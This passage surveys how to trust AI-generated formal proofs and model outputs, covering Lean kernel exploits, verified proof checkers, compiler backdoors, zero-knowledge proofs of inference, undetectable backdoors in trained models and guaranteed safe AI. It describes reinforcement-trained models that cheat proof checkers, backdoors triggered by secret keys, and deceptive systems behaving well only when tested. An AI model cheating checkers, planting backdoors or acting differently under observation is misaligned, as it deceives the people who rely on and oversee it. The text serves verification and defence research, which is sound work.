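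The checkers' verdicts also matter more as proofs grow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres has about 500,000 lines and took some 20 years of human work (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had generated in 11 days. Nobody is going to read all of those lines, and even rechecking them takes unusual equipment. Xena describes running out of memory and compiling the proof only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians and Lean users used con-leche to check it.

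### A wager on an undetected false proof

After the Collatz episode, a formal-methods specialist who has worked in computer security bet another, who programs and reviews Lean's extensions, $256 that an AI-generated false proof would fool experts within a year. The security specialist wins if someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and takes at least 48 hours to expose, even though at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem statement. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

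The security specialist argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on theorem proving, and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat. As models improve, some of their tricks will get past a quick expert review. Attackers have also broken systems in ways their designers never considered. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, repeatedly reading some memory cells changes the contents of neighbouring ones. A harmless-looking proof might corrupt a checker's memory in a similar way.

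The Lean programmer also expects more bugs and more cheating models, but thinks experts will catch them quickly. Comparator exports every proof as plain data, which investigators can check in many ways without running the attacker's code. An exploit that gets past the kernel is likely to look wrong in at least one of these checks. In the Collatz case, writing the malformed definition as ordinary source code produces an error before the definition reaches the kernel. The programs needed for such exploits also tend to be easy to spot. A small exploit buried in millions of generated lines would be harder to find, and the Lean programmer counts this among the serious risks.

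The Collatz disproof would be weak support for the security specialist. Three days passed between its publication and Gopinathan's report, but the security specialist concedes that reviewers of the proof could tell it was a cheat. A misleading theorem statement seems a more promising way to win the bet, because additional kernels don't protect against it. The Lean programmer admits to having thought less about this possibility.

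## Proof checkers that are themselves proved correct

Extra kernels make it harder for a false proof to pass every check, but each kernel may have bugs too. The alternative is to prove that a checker never accepts a false theorem. Since a processor runs machine code, a complete proof has to connect the rules of the logic to the exact bytes of the checker's machine code.

### Candle

*Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025) presents such a proof for a new version of HOL Light. The original HOL Light has a kernel of only about 400 lines, but its users also trust the OCaml compiler, which translates those lines, and the OCaml language, which protects the "theorem" type. That protection had flaws. For example, OCaml for years let programs overwrite the characters of a text string, so a user could rename a constant inside a theorem that the kernel had already proved.

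Candle replaces OCaml with CakeML, a similar language whose compiler has a machine-checked correctness proof. The argument for Candle's soundness has four layers:

- **The logic.** Each inference rule of higher-order logic preserves truth, if one interprets types as sets and expressions as their elements.
- **The kernel.** Its functions construct only theorems that follow by these rules.
- **The user's programs.** None of these can get around the LCF design and create a "theorem" value without the kernel.
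- **The compiler.** The machine code behaves as the CakeML program does.

Together these layers establish that every theorem the machine code writes to a special output channel is valid in higher-order logic. The guarantee is limited to this channel because a user's program can print any text on the ordinary output, including "False is a theorem". Only the kernel can write to the special channel, and it writes each theorem together with its context, which consists of the definitions and axioms the user has introduced. The consumer has to read the context too, because a user may add a contradictory axiom and then derive anything.

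By default, the special channel goes to the same screen as everything else, so someone reading only the screen cannot tell a real theorem from a printed imitation. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* explains that users can redirect the channel by editing a C function and rebuilding the system.

The proof does not cover that C function, which belongs to a short file that connects Candle to the operating system and is translated by an ordinary C compiler. The proof assumes that Linux loads the machine code correctly, leaves Candle's memory alone, and handles input and output according to a formal model. It also assumes that the x86-64 processor matches a formal model of its instructions, and that there is a universe of sets large enough to interpret all the types in the logic. The theorem allows Candle to stop early if it runs out of memory.

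HOL4, another LCF-style proof assistant, checked all of this. HOL4 has no comparable correctness proof and runs on an ordinary compiler, so it becomes part of the trusted base. For a consumer who receives proofs from strangers, trusting HOL4 is still better than trusting an unverified checker. An attacker can design a proof to exploit a bug in the checker that the consumer runs, whereas HOL4 only had to check one development correctly, written by people who were trying to get it right.

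### Lean4Lean

Candle cannot check Lean proofs, because Lean has a different and more complicated logic. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes a checker for Lean that closely follows the official C++ kernel. Carneiro wrote it in Lean so that people could also use Lean to prove it correct. It checked Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, and its dependencies in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official kernel.

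The specification is a short list of typing rules. They define when

Γ ⊢ e ≡ e′ : α,

which means that, given the variables listed in Γ, the expressions e and e′ are equal by definition and have type α. Carneiro proved that the central functions of the checker respect these rules. If the checker infers a type for an expression, the rules give the expression that type, and if it reports that two expressions are equal, the rules make them equal.

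This proof covers a checker that works with a fixed set of definitions. It doesn't yet cover the function that adds a new definition or theorem, and nobody can use the kernel without that function. It also omits projections and all inductive types, including the nested ones involved in the Collatz bug.

Another gap is in the theory. Some of the kernel's shortcuts rely on *unique typing*, the principle that if an expression has two types, those types are equal by definition. Carneiro published a proof of it in 2019, but in his *Lean4Lean* talk slides, Carneiro (2024) reports that he found a mistake in the proof while formalising it. He still believes the principle is true, and Lean's consistency doesn't depend on it, because another argument for consistency avoids it.

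The unfinished proof has already exposed a serious bug. Lean packs a few summary numbers about each expression into 64 bits so that the kernel can quickly tell whether the expression contains certain variables. If a number was too large for its field, Lean printed an error message and carried on with the value 0, which means "no variables". Carneiro took a variable u and wrapped it 2^24 times in max(0, ·), which leaves its value unchanged. Lean then treated the result as a constant. Doing the same with another variable v gave the same constant, so Lean treated u and v as equal, which makes it possible to prove False.

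No test had found this bug. Carneiro discovered it when he could not prove a lemma about the shortcut and worked backwards from that failure to an exploit. Lean now stops when the number overflows. But Lean's logic still contains the old definition of the shortcut, so Lean4Lean's correctness proof has to assume a statement about it that is, strictly speaking, false.

The project's status changed quickly in 2026. In January, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, the summary of a POPL talk, listed the soundness of Lean's logic as still unformalised. In August, de Moura wrote that the consistency proof did not cover inductive types, and that completing this part would have revealed the Collatz bug. By mid-October, he expected the whole verification to be finished within a few months. On 3 December, Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had finished the theory, though nobody had published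 the result.

### con-leche and con-ron

Breitner had decided in July not to wait. He first asked Claude for a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simple system of set theory. Whenever this checker simplified e to e′, for example, it also had to prove that both expressions stand for the same set. Such a checker needs no general correctness proof, because every run produces a proof of its own result. Breitner's checker handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use.

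Breitner's next checker, con-leche, has one correctness proof that covers every run. According to de Moura, Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, some model in set theory makes all of them true. No model makes False true, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False, provided that the set theory is consistent. The proof does not slow the checker, which executes 31% fewer instructions on Mathlib than the official kernel.

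Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof. Unlike Candle's theorem, con-leche's theorem is about the source program, so users must still trust Lean's compiler, its runtime and its library for large whole numbers. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved in Lean that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. Users can run both checkers, and a fault in Lean's runtime is unlikely to recur in Rust's, although both compilers normally use the LLVM toolkit to generate machine code.

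Both checkers were soon tested on the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and both accepted it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) adds that nanoda also accepted the proof, in less than 28 minutes, and that Lean4Lean accepted all 175,187 of the proof's modules.

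### Gödel's second theorem

Candle's proof and con-leche's both make assumptions about set theory that better engineering could not have removed, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931).

Let F be a consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic. The first theorem supplies a statement G, which F cannot prove. G asserts that no number encodes a proof of G in F. The argument for the theorem shows that if F is consistent, then F has no proof of G, and this is exactly what G asserts. F is strong enough to carry out that argument itself, so F proves

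if F is consistent, then G.

If F also proved "F is consistent", it would prove G, which is impossible. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

If F could prove the soundness of a checker for proofs in F, it could also prove that the checker never accepts a proof of 0 = 1, since 0 = 1 is false. If the checker accepts every valid proof in F, this amounts to proving that F is consistent. The soundness proof therefore needs an assumption that F cannot prove.

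Lean comes close to the limit. It sorts types into an infinite sequence of universes, each larger than the one before, but any single proof uses only finitely many. According to Carneiro's 2024 slides, each proof can be interpreted in standard set theory with k inaccessible cardinals, for some finite k. For any particular k, Lean can prove that this set theory is consistent. It cannot prove this for all k in one statement, because that would imply Lean's own consistency.

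A logical system can prove that a weaker one is consistent, sometimes from surprisingly few assumptions. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM $\vdash$ Con(ZF)*, formally proves that ZF, which is standard set theory without the axiom of choice, is consistent. The proof uses only a fragment of Lean's logic, with two of the universes above the propositions, and its only axiom is that every statement is true or false.

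### Harrison's proofs about HOL Light

John Harrison, who created HOL Light, approached the limit from both sides in *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006). Using HOL Light itself, he proved two results:

HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent.

HOL with an extra axiom proves that HOL is consistent.

To prove consistency, Harrison had to construct a model, which assigns a set to every type. HOL has a type of truth values, bool, a type of individuals, ind, and function types built from these. The axiom of infinity makes ind infinite. Without it, ind may have just one member, and every type is then finite. The type bool has 2 members, bool → bool has 2² = 4, and (bool → bool) → bool has 2⁴ = 16. All these finite sets fit inside the natural numbers, which full HOL has.

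With the axiom of infinity, ind is as large as the natural numbers, ind → bool is larger, (ind → bool) → bool is larger again, and so on without end. HOL can construct each of these types, but the model needs one set large enough to contain them all, and HOL cannot prove that such a set exists. Harrison's extra axiom supplies a type I that is larger than ind and requires that whenever a set is smaller than I, the set of all its subsets is also smaller than I. The natural numbers already have this second property, because a finite set has only finitely many subsets, so essentially the same construction works with or without the axiom of infinity.

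Harrison's proof without infinity is useful evidence about full HOL's inference rules, because removing that one axiom leaves the rules unchanged. A mistake in a rule, such as one that lets a substitution confuse two variables, would very probably make the smaller system inconsistent too. The proof rules out that inconsistency without assuming anything beyond HOL.

Harrison used HOL Light to check a proof about HOL Light, so a bug in it could in principle have kept the check from detecting that bug. He worked with a hand-made mathematical model of the OCaml code and left out the part of the kernel that handles new definitions. Kumar, Rob Arthan, Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens later added definitions and a verified implementation, in work that led to Candle. Candle's assumption about a universe of sets has the same purpose as Harrison's axiom.

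### What the limit still allows

Soundness combines two claims:

1. If the program accepts a proof of A, then A follows from the rules of the logic.
2. If A follows from the rules, then A is true.

Gödel's theorem restricts only claim 2. Claim 1 is about a program and finite pieces of text, and its proof needs no strong axioms. The claim can hold even for a program that faithfully implements contradictory rules. Lean4Lean's finished proofs establish claims of the first kind. They are useful even without claim 2, because the Collatz bug, like most of the bugs found in Lean's kernel in 2026, was a programming mistake rather than a flaw in the logic.

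Carneiro thinks it unlikely that anyone can prove in Lean that a Lean checker always finishes, since such proofs usually need assumptions about as strong as consistency. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand also showed that this property fails for Lean's current rules by finding an expression that can be simplified forever. Lean4Lean therefore stops after 1,000 nested calls, which is enough for all of Mathlib. The limit can make it reject a valid proof but cannot make it accept an invalid one.

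### Thompson's compiler

A proof about a checker's source code says nothing about a compiler that mistranslates it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how bad this can be in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a C compiler that worked like this:

```
to compile a program s:
    if s is the Unix login program, add a secret password
    if s is the C compiler, add these two rules
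    translate the result
```

Thompson's attack starts with these rules in the compiler's source code. The attacker compiles that source once, installs the resulting binary (the machine code that the computer runs), and then deletes the rules from the source. When someone compiles the clean source with the installed binary, the binary recognises the C compiler and adds both rules to the new binary. The fault survives every rebuild, and nobody can find it by reading the source code.

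Antivirus companies found a similar attack in 2009. A virus called Induc infected installations of the Delphi programming system, which then put the virus into every program they compiled.

A compiler with a special rule for compiling con-leche could make it accept one chosen false theorem, and con-leche's correctness proof would still hold. According to CakeML, its developers guarded against this attack on their own compiler, which translates a program through eight intermediate languages. They defined the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4 and had HOL4 calculate its value on the compiler's own source. The calculation yields the machine code and a theorem that this code is the correct result, so no existing compiler has to translate CakeML's. An attacker would instead have to corrupt the compiler that built HOL4 so that HOL4 accepted a false theorem about CakeML, which is much harder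 than adding a password.

### Diverse double-compiling

Most compilers have no such proof. David A. Wheeler published a test for them in 2005 and extended it in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. Let A be the binary of a suspect compiler and s its published source code. The test also needs a different compiler, T, that can compile s.

1. Compile s with A. The output should be identical to A, bit for bit.
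2. Compile s with T, and call the output B.
3. Compile s again, this time with B, and call the output C.
4. Compare C with A.

B's machine code normally looks nothing like A's, because T generates code in its own way. But B should behave as s specifies, and so should A if it has not been tampered with, so both should produce the same output from the same input. Compiling s with A produces A, and compiling s with B produces C, so C should be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's rules, C lacks them and the comparison fails.

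The main assumption is that T doesn't insert the same fault when it compiles s. The test still works if T is slow, has bugs that don't affect s, or even has a backdoor aimed at other programs. To pass the test, an attacker has to corrupt A and T in a coordinated way, and the user can repeat the test with other compilers that the attacker didn't foresee. The test also requires compilation to be deterministic and the computer and comparison program to be trustworthy.

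Wheeler formally proved that the method works under its assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, the most widely used free C compiler at the time. Another was a Lisp compiler that Wolfgang Goerigk had deliberately corrupted in earlier research, and the method detected the corruption. A mismatch can have a harmless cause, such as a compiler that writes the current date into its output. A match shows only that A corresponds to s, so someone still has to read s to rule out a backdoor in the source.

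### Building compilers from a tiny seed

Another way to avoid an infected compiler is to build one without using an existing compiler. Volunteers in the Bootstrappable Builds project start from a *seed*, a binary so small that a person can check every byte against the processor's manual. The best-known seed, hex0, only converts pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes, which lets a programmer write machine code as text with comments.

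The builder uses hex0 to make a slightly more convenient version that allows labels, then an assembler, then a compiler for a small part of C. That compiler builds GNU Mes, whose more capable C compiler builds the Tiny C Compiler. The Tiny C Compiler can build an old version of GCC, and successive versions of GCC lead to a modern one. At each stage the input is source code that people can read.

In 2023, the developers of Guix, a system for building and installing software, announced that they could trace more than 22,000 packages back to a 357-byte version of hex0. Their builds still ran on an existing Linux kernel and used an existing binary of Guile, the language in which Guix describes its builds. Either could in principle alter the results. People also have to read the source code of every stage, which is far longer than 357 bytes. Even so, a compiler built this way is a strong candidate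 for T in Wheeler's test.

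## Interactive and cryptographic proofs about a model's outputs

A correct proof checker never accepts a false theorem. If a consumer tolerates a tiny, known chance of accepting a false claim, they can check some claims with far less work, including claims about the result of a very large computation. The chance depends on random numbers the consumer picks, so a dishonest producer cannot raise it.

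Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs* in 1985. In these proofs, the consumer's checker sends the producer a series of questions, usually chosen at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. The protocol's *soundness error* is the highest probability with which any producer, even one with unlimited computing power, can make the checker accept a false claim.

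### Checking a sum without adding it up

The sumcheck protocol, which Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, describe as a building block for proofs about neural networks, lets a producer prove the value of a long sum. Take a very short one. The producer claims that if we evaluate

h(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + 1

for each combination of x and y from 0 and 1, the four values add up to 11. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101.

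1. The producer adds up the values over y only and sends the result, 7x + 2.
2. The consumer checks that this gives 11 in total for x = 0 and x = 1 (2 + 9). The consumer then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and puts it in for x. The result is 37, so the producer now has to prove that h(5, 0) + h(5, 1) = 37.
3. The producer sends h(5, y), which is 15y + 11.
4. The consumer checks that 11 + 26 = 37 and picks another random number, say 4. The producer's formula gives 71 for y = 4. The consumer computes h(5, 4) directly, also gets 71, and accepts.

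Suppose the producer had claimed 12 instead. The first message would have to be a line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, such as 8x + 2. This line differs from the true one, and two different lines meet in at most one point. The consumer picks that point with probability at most 1/101. Otherwise, the producer must prove another false claim. The second round gives the producer one more chance of at most 1/101, and after that the consumer detects any remaining false claim by calculating h. The soundness error is therefore at most 2/101, or about 2%.

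In general, the error is at most md/p for m variables, where d is the highest power of any variable and p is the prime used for the arithmetic. With 30 variables, d = 2 and p = 2^61 − 1, this bound is about 2.6 × 10^−17. The sum then has more than a billion terms, but the consumer needs only 30 short rounds and one evaluation of h. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) presents a machine-checked analysis of the protocol in Isabelle.

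The producer must send each line before learning the next random number. A producer who knew that the consumer would pick 5 could send a false line that meets the true one at 5.

Adi Shamir proved in the early 1990s that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. One such question is whether a social network lacks a group of 300 mutual friends. Nobody knows a short ordinary certificate that such a group is absent. But the honest producer may need an impractical amount of computation to give the interactive proof.

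### Models that prove their answers

If a language model scores 90% on algebra tests, a student who asks it one question still doesn't know whether that answer is correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) propose training *self-proving models*, which answer a question and then convince a fixed checker that the answer is right.

Soundness is a guarantee about the checker that holds for every question and every wrong answer, whichever model gave it. *Verifiability* is the probability that a particular model gives an answer the checker accepts, averaged over some range of questions. If the verifiability is β and the soundness error is s, at least a fraction β − s of the model's answers are correct. Training can raise β, but bad training cannot weaken the checker, because people write the checker by hand and prove it sound.

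Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. The model receives two whole numbers of up to 10,000 and has to output the largest number that divides both, followed by a proof. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6 and the proof is the pair (−1, 3), because

−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6.

The checker confirms that this equation holds and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides the left side of the equation, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. The prover sends one message, the checker asks no random questions, and the soundness error is zero. The proof is a certificate of the same kind as Cole's factors.

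The researchers trained a small GPT model with 6.3 million parameters in several ways and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

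The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to find the two numbers in the proof. The models also proved some answers that need more steps than their training examples showed, so they had learned more than how to copy the algorithm for a fixed number of steps. Training with rewards worked slowly, taking four million rounds, compared with 100,000 for each of the other methods.

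A rejected answer may well be correct. In the second row of the table, the checker rejected 39.7% of the outputs, but only 1.2% of the answers were wrong, so about 97% of the rejected outputs had the right answer with a faulty proof. Even for the best model, about two thirds of the rejected outputs had the right answer. A consumer who gets a rejection should ask again or compute the answer another way.

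Each model in this study handles a single task, and the task needs a checker with a proof of soundness. This works for mathematics in Lean, where Lean is the checker, but not for medical advice, because nobody can write a program that recognises correct advice. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies checkers that are trained models, which could cover more tasks. But a trained checker has no proof of soundness, so a persuasive wrong answer may get past it.

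### Proofs that a particular model ran

Qu, Sun and colleagues point out in *zkGPT* that a company serving a model over the internet may charge for a large model and secretly answer with a smaller one. Users could check for this by rerunning the model if they had its weights, but most companies keep them secret. A *zero-knowledge proof of inference* lets the company prove that the answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights.

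Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main components, which fit together like this:

1. The company publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short fingerprint that hides them and that the company cannot later match to different weights.
2. Someone translates the model into a *circuit*, a system of equations in whole numbers modulo a prime. Weighted sums become additions and multiplications. For functions that are awkward to write this way, a public table lists the allowed pairs of inputs and outputs.
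3. The company runs the model and proves that all the equations hold, typically working back from the output layer to the input. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum, so the sumcheck protocol suits this step well.
4. This leaves a claim about the weights at a random point, which the company proves using the commitment.

The consumer then knows that some set of weights matches the commitment and, in the declared architecture, turns this input into this output. The output may still be wrong. If the committed model wrongly answers that 2^67 − 1 is prime, the company can produce a valid proof that the model gave this answer. The proof also doesn't show that the model is safe or free of hidden behaviour. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that the company may even have done less computation than the declared size suggests.

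Proofs of inference are more useful when combined with other evidence. If an auditor has examined a model, or a verifier has proved something about it, a proof of inference can show that a given answer came from that same model. The match has to be exact, however, and current systems convert the weights and intermediate values to whole numbers. If the company serves customers with a floating-point version, the proof is about a different computation.

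### Proving times and proof sizes

Xia and colleagues collected figures for several systems. The one for zkPyTorch comes from *Toward Web 4.0* (2026).

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | One A100 graphics card | 0.39 s |
| zkPyTorch, 2025 | Llama 3, 8 billion | One processor core | 150 s |
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2, 124 million | Processor server | 0.68 s |
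| DeepProve, 2026 | Gemma 3, 270 million | Processor servers | 0.69–0.94 s |
| zkAgent, 2026 | GPT-2, 124 million | Processor server | 0.30 s |
| Attestable, 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 graphics card | 0.019 s |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the hardware and security levels differ, and tokens (the word fragments that models process) are counted differently. The zkLLM figure is for reading a 2,048-token prompt in one pass, which took over 13 minutes to prove, while the DeepProve and zkAgent figures are for generating a whole text.

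The proofs are small. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that, for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a 183-kilobyte proof, which took 2.36 seconds to check. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, with a proof of about 6.9 kilobytes for each. Attestable's proofs are larger, at 4.4 to 7.9 megabytes.

Proving a model's output takes far more computation than running the model. On a machine with 192 processor cores, Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token run of GPT-2, about 1,560 times as long as the run itself. The proof needed 240 gigabytes of memory, and a proof for 256 tokens needed 532 gigabytes. Their own system splits the model into parts and proves them in parallel, which made proving up to 6.84 times faster.

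Attestable's speed would make proofs practical for many uses of a mid-sized model. But noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that by 12 August 2026 Attestable had not said which proof system it uses. Without knowing the proof system, a consumer cannot determine the soundness error or what an accepted proof means. For the largest commercial models, *Beyond Training* (2026) rates proofs of inference as still needing research and development, and none of the four vendors it examined offered them.

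A company can also commit to every intermediate value and reveal only a random selection for the consumer to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes such a protocol. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, checking takes 12.4 milliseconds, and the proof is about 3.4 megabytes. Because the consumer sees only part of the computation, a small deviation is more likely to go undetected than with a full proof.

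### Chaining proofs

One program's output is often another's input. A company might retrieve documents, summarise them with one model and draft a reply with another, with each step running on a different firm's computers. Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer describe a way to check such a chain in *Proof-carrying data* (2012). Every message carries a short proof that it and everything that led to it obey an agreed rule. Each party checks the proofs it receives, does its own step, and attaches a new proof covering that step and all the earlier ones.

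The person at the end checks only the last proof and doesn't have to trust any of the earlier parties or their checkers. The rule can require that every step ran correctly, that every program carried the system administrator's signature, or that the programs have safety proofs like those Necula and Lee attached to packet filters. But even if every model in the chain runs correctly, the first one can still output a made-up document.

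### What the consumer still trusts

The trusted base of a cryptographic proof includes the checker, as always, and three further things.

**Cryptographic assumptions.** The sumcheck protocol is sound against any producer, however much computing power it has, but most short proofs are only *computationally* sound. There are proofs of false claims that would pass the check, and the consumer relies on nobody having enough computing power to find one. If someone finds a fast way to break the commitment scheme, a company could switch models after committing to one.

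The circuit has to describe the model correctly, and a single missing condition can make a proof worthless. For a ReLU unit with input x and output y, the equation y(y − x) = 0 allows y to be only 0 or x. The circuit must also require that y be at least 0 and at least x, which leaves only the right value. If the programmer forgets these two conditions, the company can set any unit's output to zero and still prove that all the equations hold.

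Exchanging dozens of messages with the proof's producer would be impractical for every user, so most systems remove the interaction with a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986. The producer computes each "random" question by applying a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, to all the messages so far. Anyone can then check the finished proof without contacting the producer. But a dishonest producer can privately try different messages until one leads to a question that lets a false claim pass. In the example with 101 numbers, this would take about a hundred attempts, so the soundness error has to be far smaller than in a live exchange; Chiesa and Tromer mention 2^−100.

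Security proofs for this last step usually treat the hash function as perfectly random, but a real hash function is a short program that anyone can run. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used this difference to make a proof system built from standard parts accept a false statement. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains the work in *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) and warns that such idealised models can give people confidence in schemes that are completely insecure in practice.

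The attack requires a computation designed to enable it. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the situation "highly contrived" and doesn't expect practical attacks to follow. A consumer who insists on a standard model architecture is probably in little danger. Someone who accepts proofs about any program a stranger supplies has more reason to worry, and can no longer rely on a security proof that covers every program.

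### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A proof of inference shows that a particular model produced an answer, but the consumer still has to decide whether to trust the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that testing a model to decide this can fail completely if its producer is dishonest.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company hides a *backdoor* in the model. It can use a secret key to make a tiny change to any application, such as altering the last digits of the amount, that reverses the decision. The model behaves normally on every application the bank is likely to try.

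The first theorem covers a bank that can only query the model, and it applies to any model if secure digital signatures exist. The company adds a signature check that changes the model's decision only when part of the application is a valid signature on the rest. Without the secret key, finding such an application is as hard as forging a signature, so the bank is very unlikely to find one by testing. The backdoor can also be built to survive further training by the bank.

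A bank that can inspect the model might notice the signature check. The second theorem covers a bank that sees everything, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose hidden weights are random and never trained. The company draws these weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. To distinguish them from ordinary random weights, the bank would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Adding the secret key to any input flips the sign of every hidden unit, which flips the answer.

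Because of this theorem, even an honest company cannot efficiently certify from the finished network that a network of this type is robust. Suppose that honest networks were robust and that an efficient program could prove it from the finished network. The program would have to fail on backdoored networks, because they are not robust and a sound checker would reject any proof that they are. Running the program would then distinguish honest networks from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out.

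The evidence has to come from the training process instead, and only the company that trained the model can supply it. A proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data is not enough, because the company in the second theorem does that and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the bank can supply the random numbers, the company can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest.

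Such proofs of training are still slow to produce. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a less demanding proof, which shows that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses. Proving the operations it covers takes about 131 seconds for one 512-token input to a model with 13 billion parameters. But it proves only the model's score on those inputs, so a model with a backdoor would still pass.

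When the bank is buying expertise as well as computing power, the company may also choose the data and the algorithm. The bank then has no description of honest training that the company could prove it followed.

The stronger theorem doesn't cover deep networks whose layers are all trained by gradient descent, and whether similar backdoors exist for them was an open question in the paper. Both theorems depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. They don't contradict the robustness proofs that verifiers find for some networks, because a sound proof of local robustness rules out any backdoor within the distance it covers, whoever trained the network. Randomised smoothing can also disable a backdoor whose changes are small compared with the noise, but a company that knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to use larger changes.

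The producer must also control more than the training labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence the model only by labelling some training examples according to a secret rule. If the model learns the rule from these examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor of this kind both worked and was impossible to reconstruct. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to get before an attacker has used it.

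## Guaranteed safe AI

*Guaranteed safe AI* is a family of proposals for proving that an AI system's actions are very unlikely to cause harm. A cryptographic proof, by contrast, can show which model gave an answer, but not what will happen if someone acts on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and a common definition. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

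Proponents of guaranteed safe AI argue that AI systems in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that testing alone cannot show that they do. To conclude with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million uses without a failure, and the conclusion holds only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers, for example, may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A deceptive system could also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

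### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI uses three components alongside the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes.

Most of the proofs about neural networks discussed earlier concern only the network's inputs and outputs. Such a proof can show that a controller never opens a valve more than 80%, but working out whether the tank will overflow requires a world model.

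In the formal definition, a policy π is the rule the AI uses to choose each action based on its past observations and actions. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier V computes or estimates a range for this number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if V(π, m) lies within limits set in advance, for example between 0.999999 and 1.

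The model returns a set of distributions so that it can leave some behaviour unspecified. For example, nobody knows the probability that a particular pedestrian will step into the road. The model can allow both possibilities without assigning a probability to either, and the verifier must then show that the car is safe in both cases.

One could instead try to understand the AI's policy and prove things about it directly. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this as an alternative but expect it to be harder in many cases, because a good policy can be more complicated than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a strategy for playing well.

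### Levels of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. For world models there are six levels:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, apart from assumptions implicit in the training data and the implementation |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A trained generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models that people have written |
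| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

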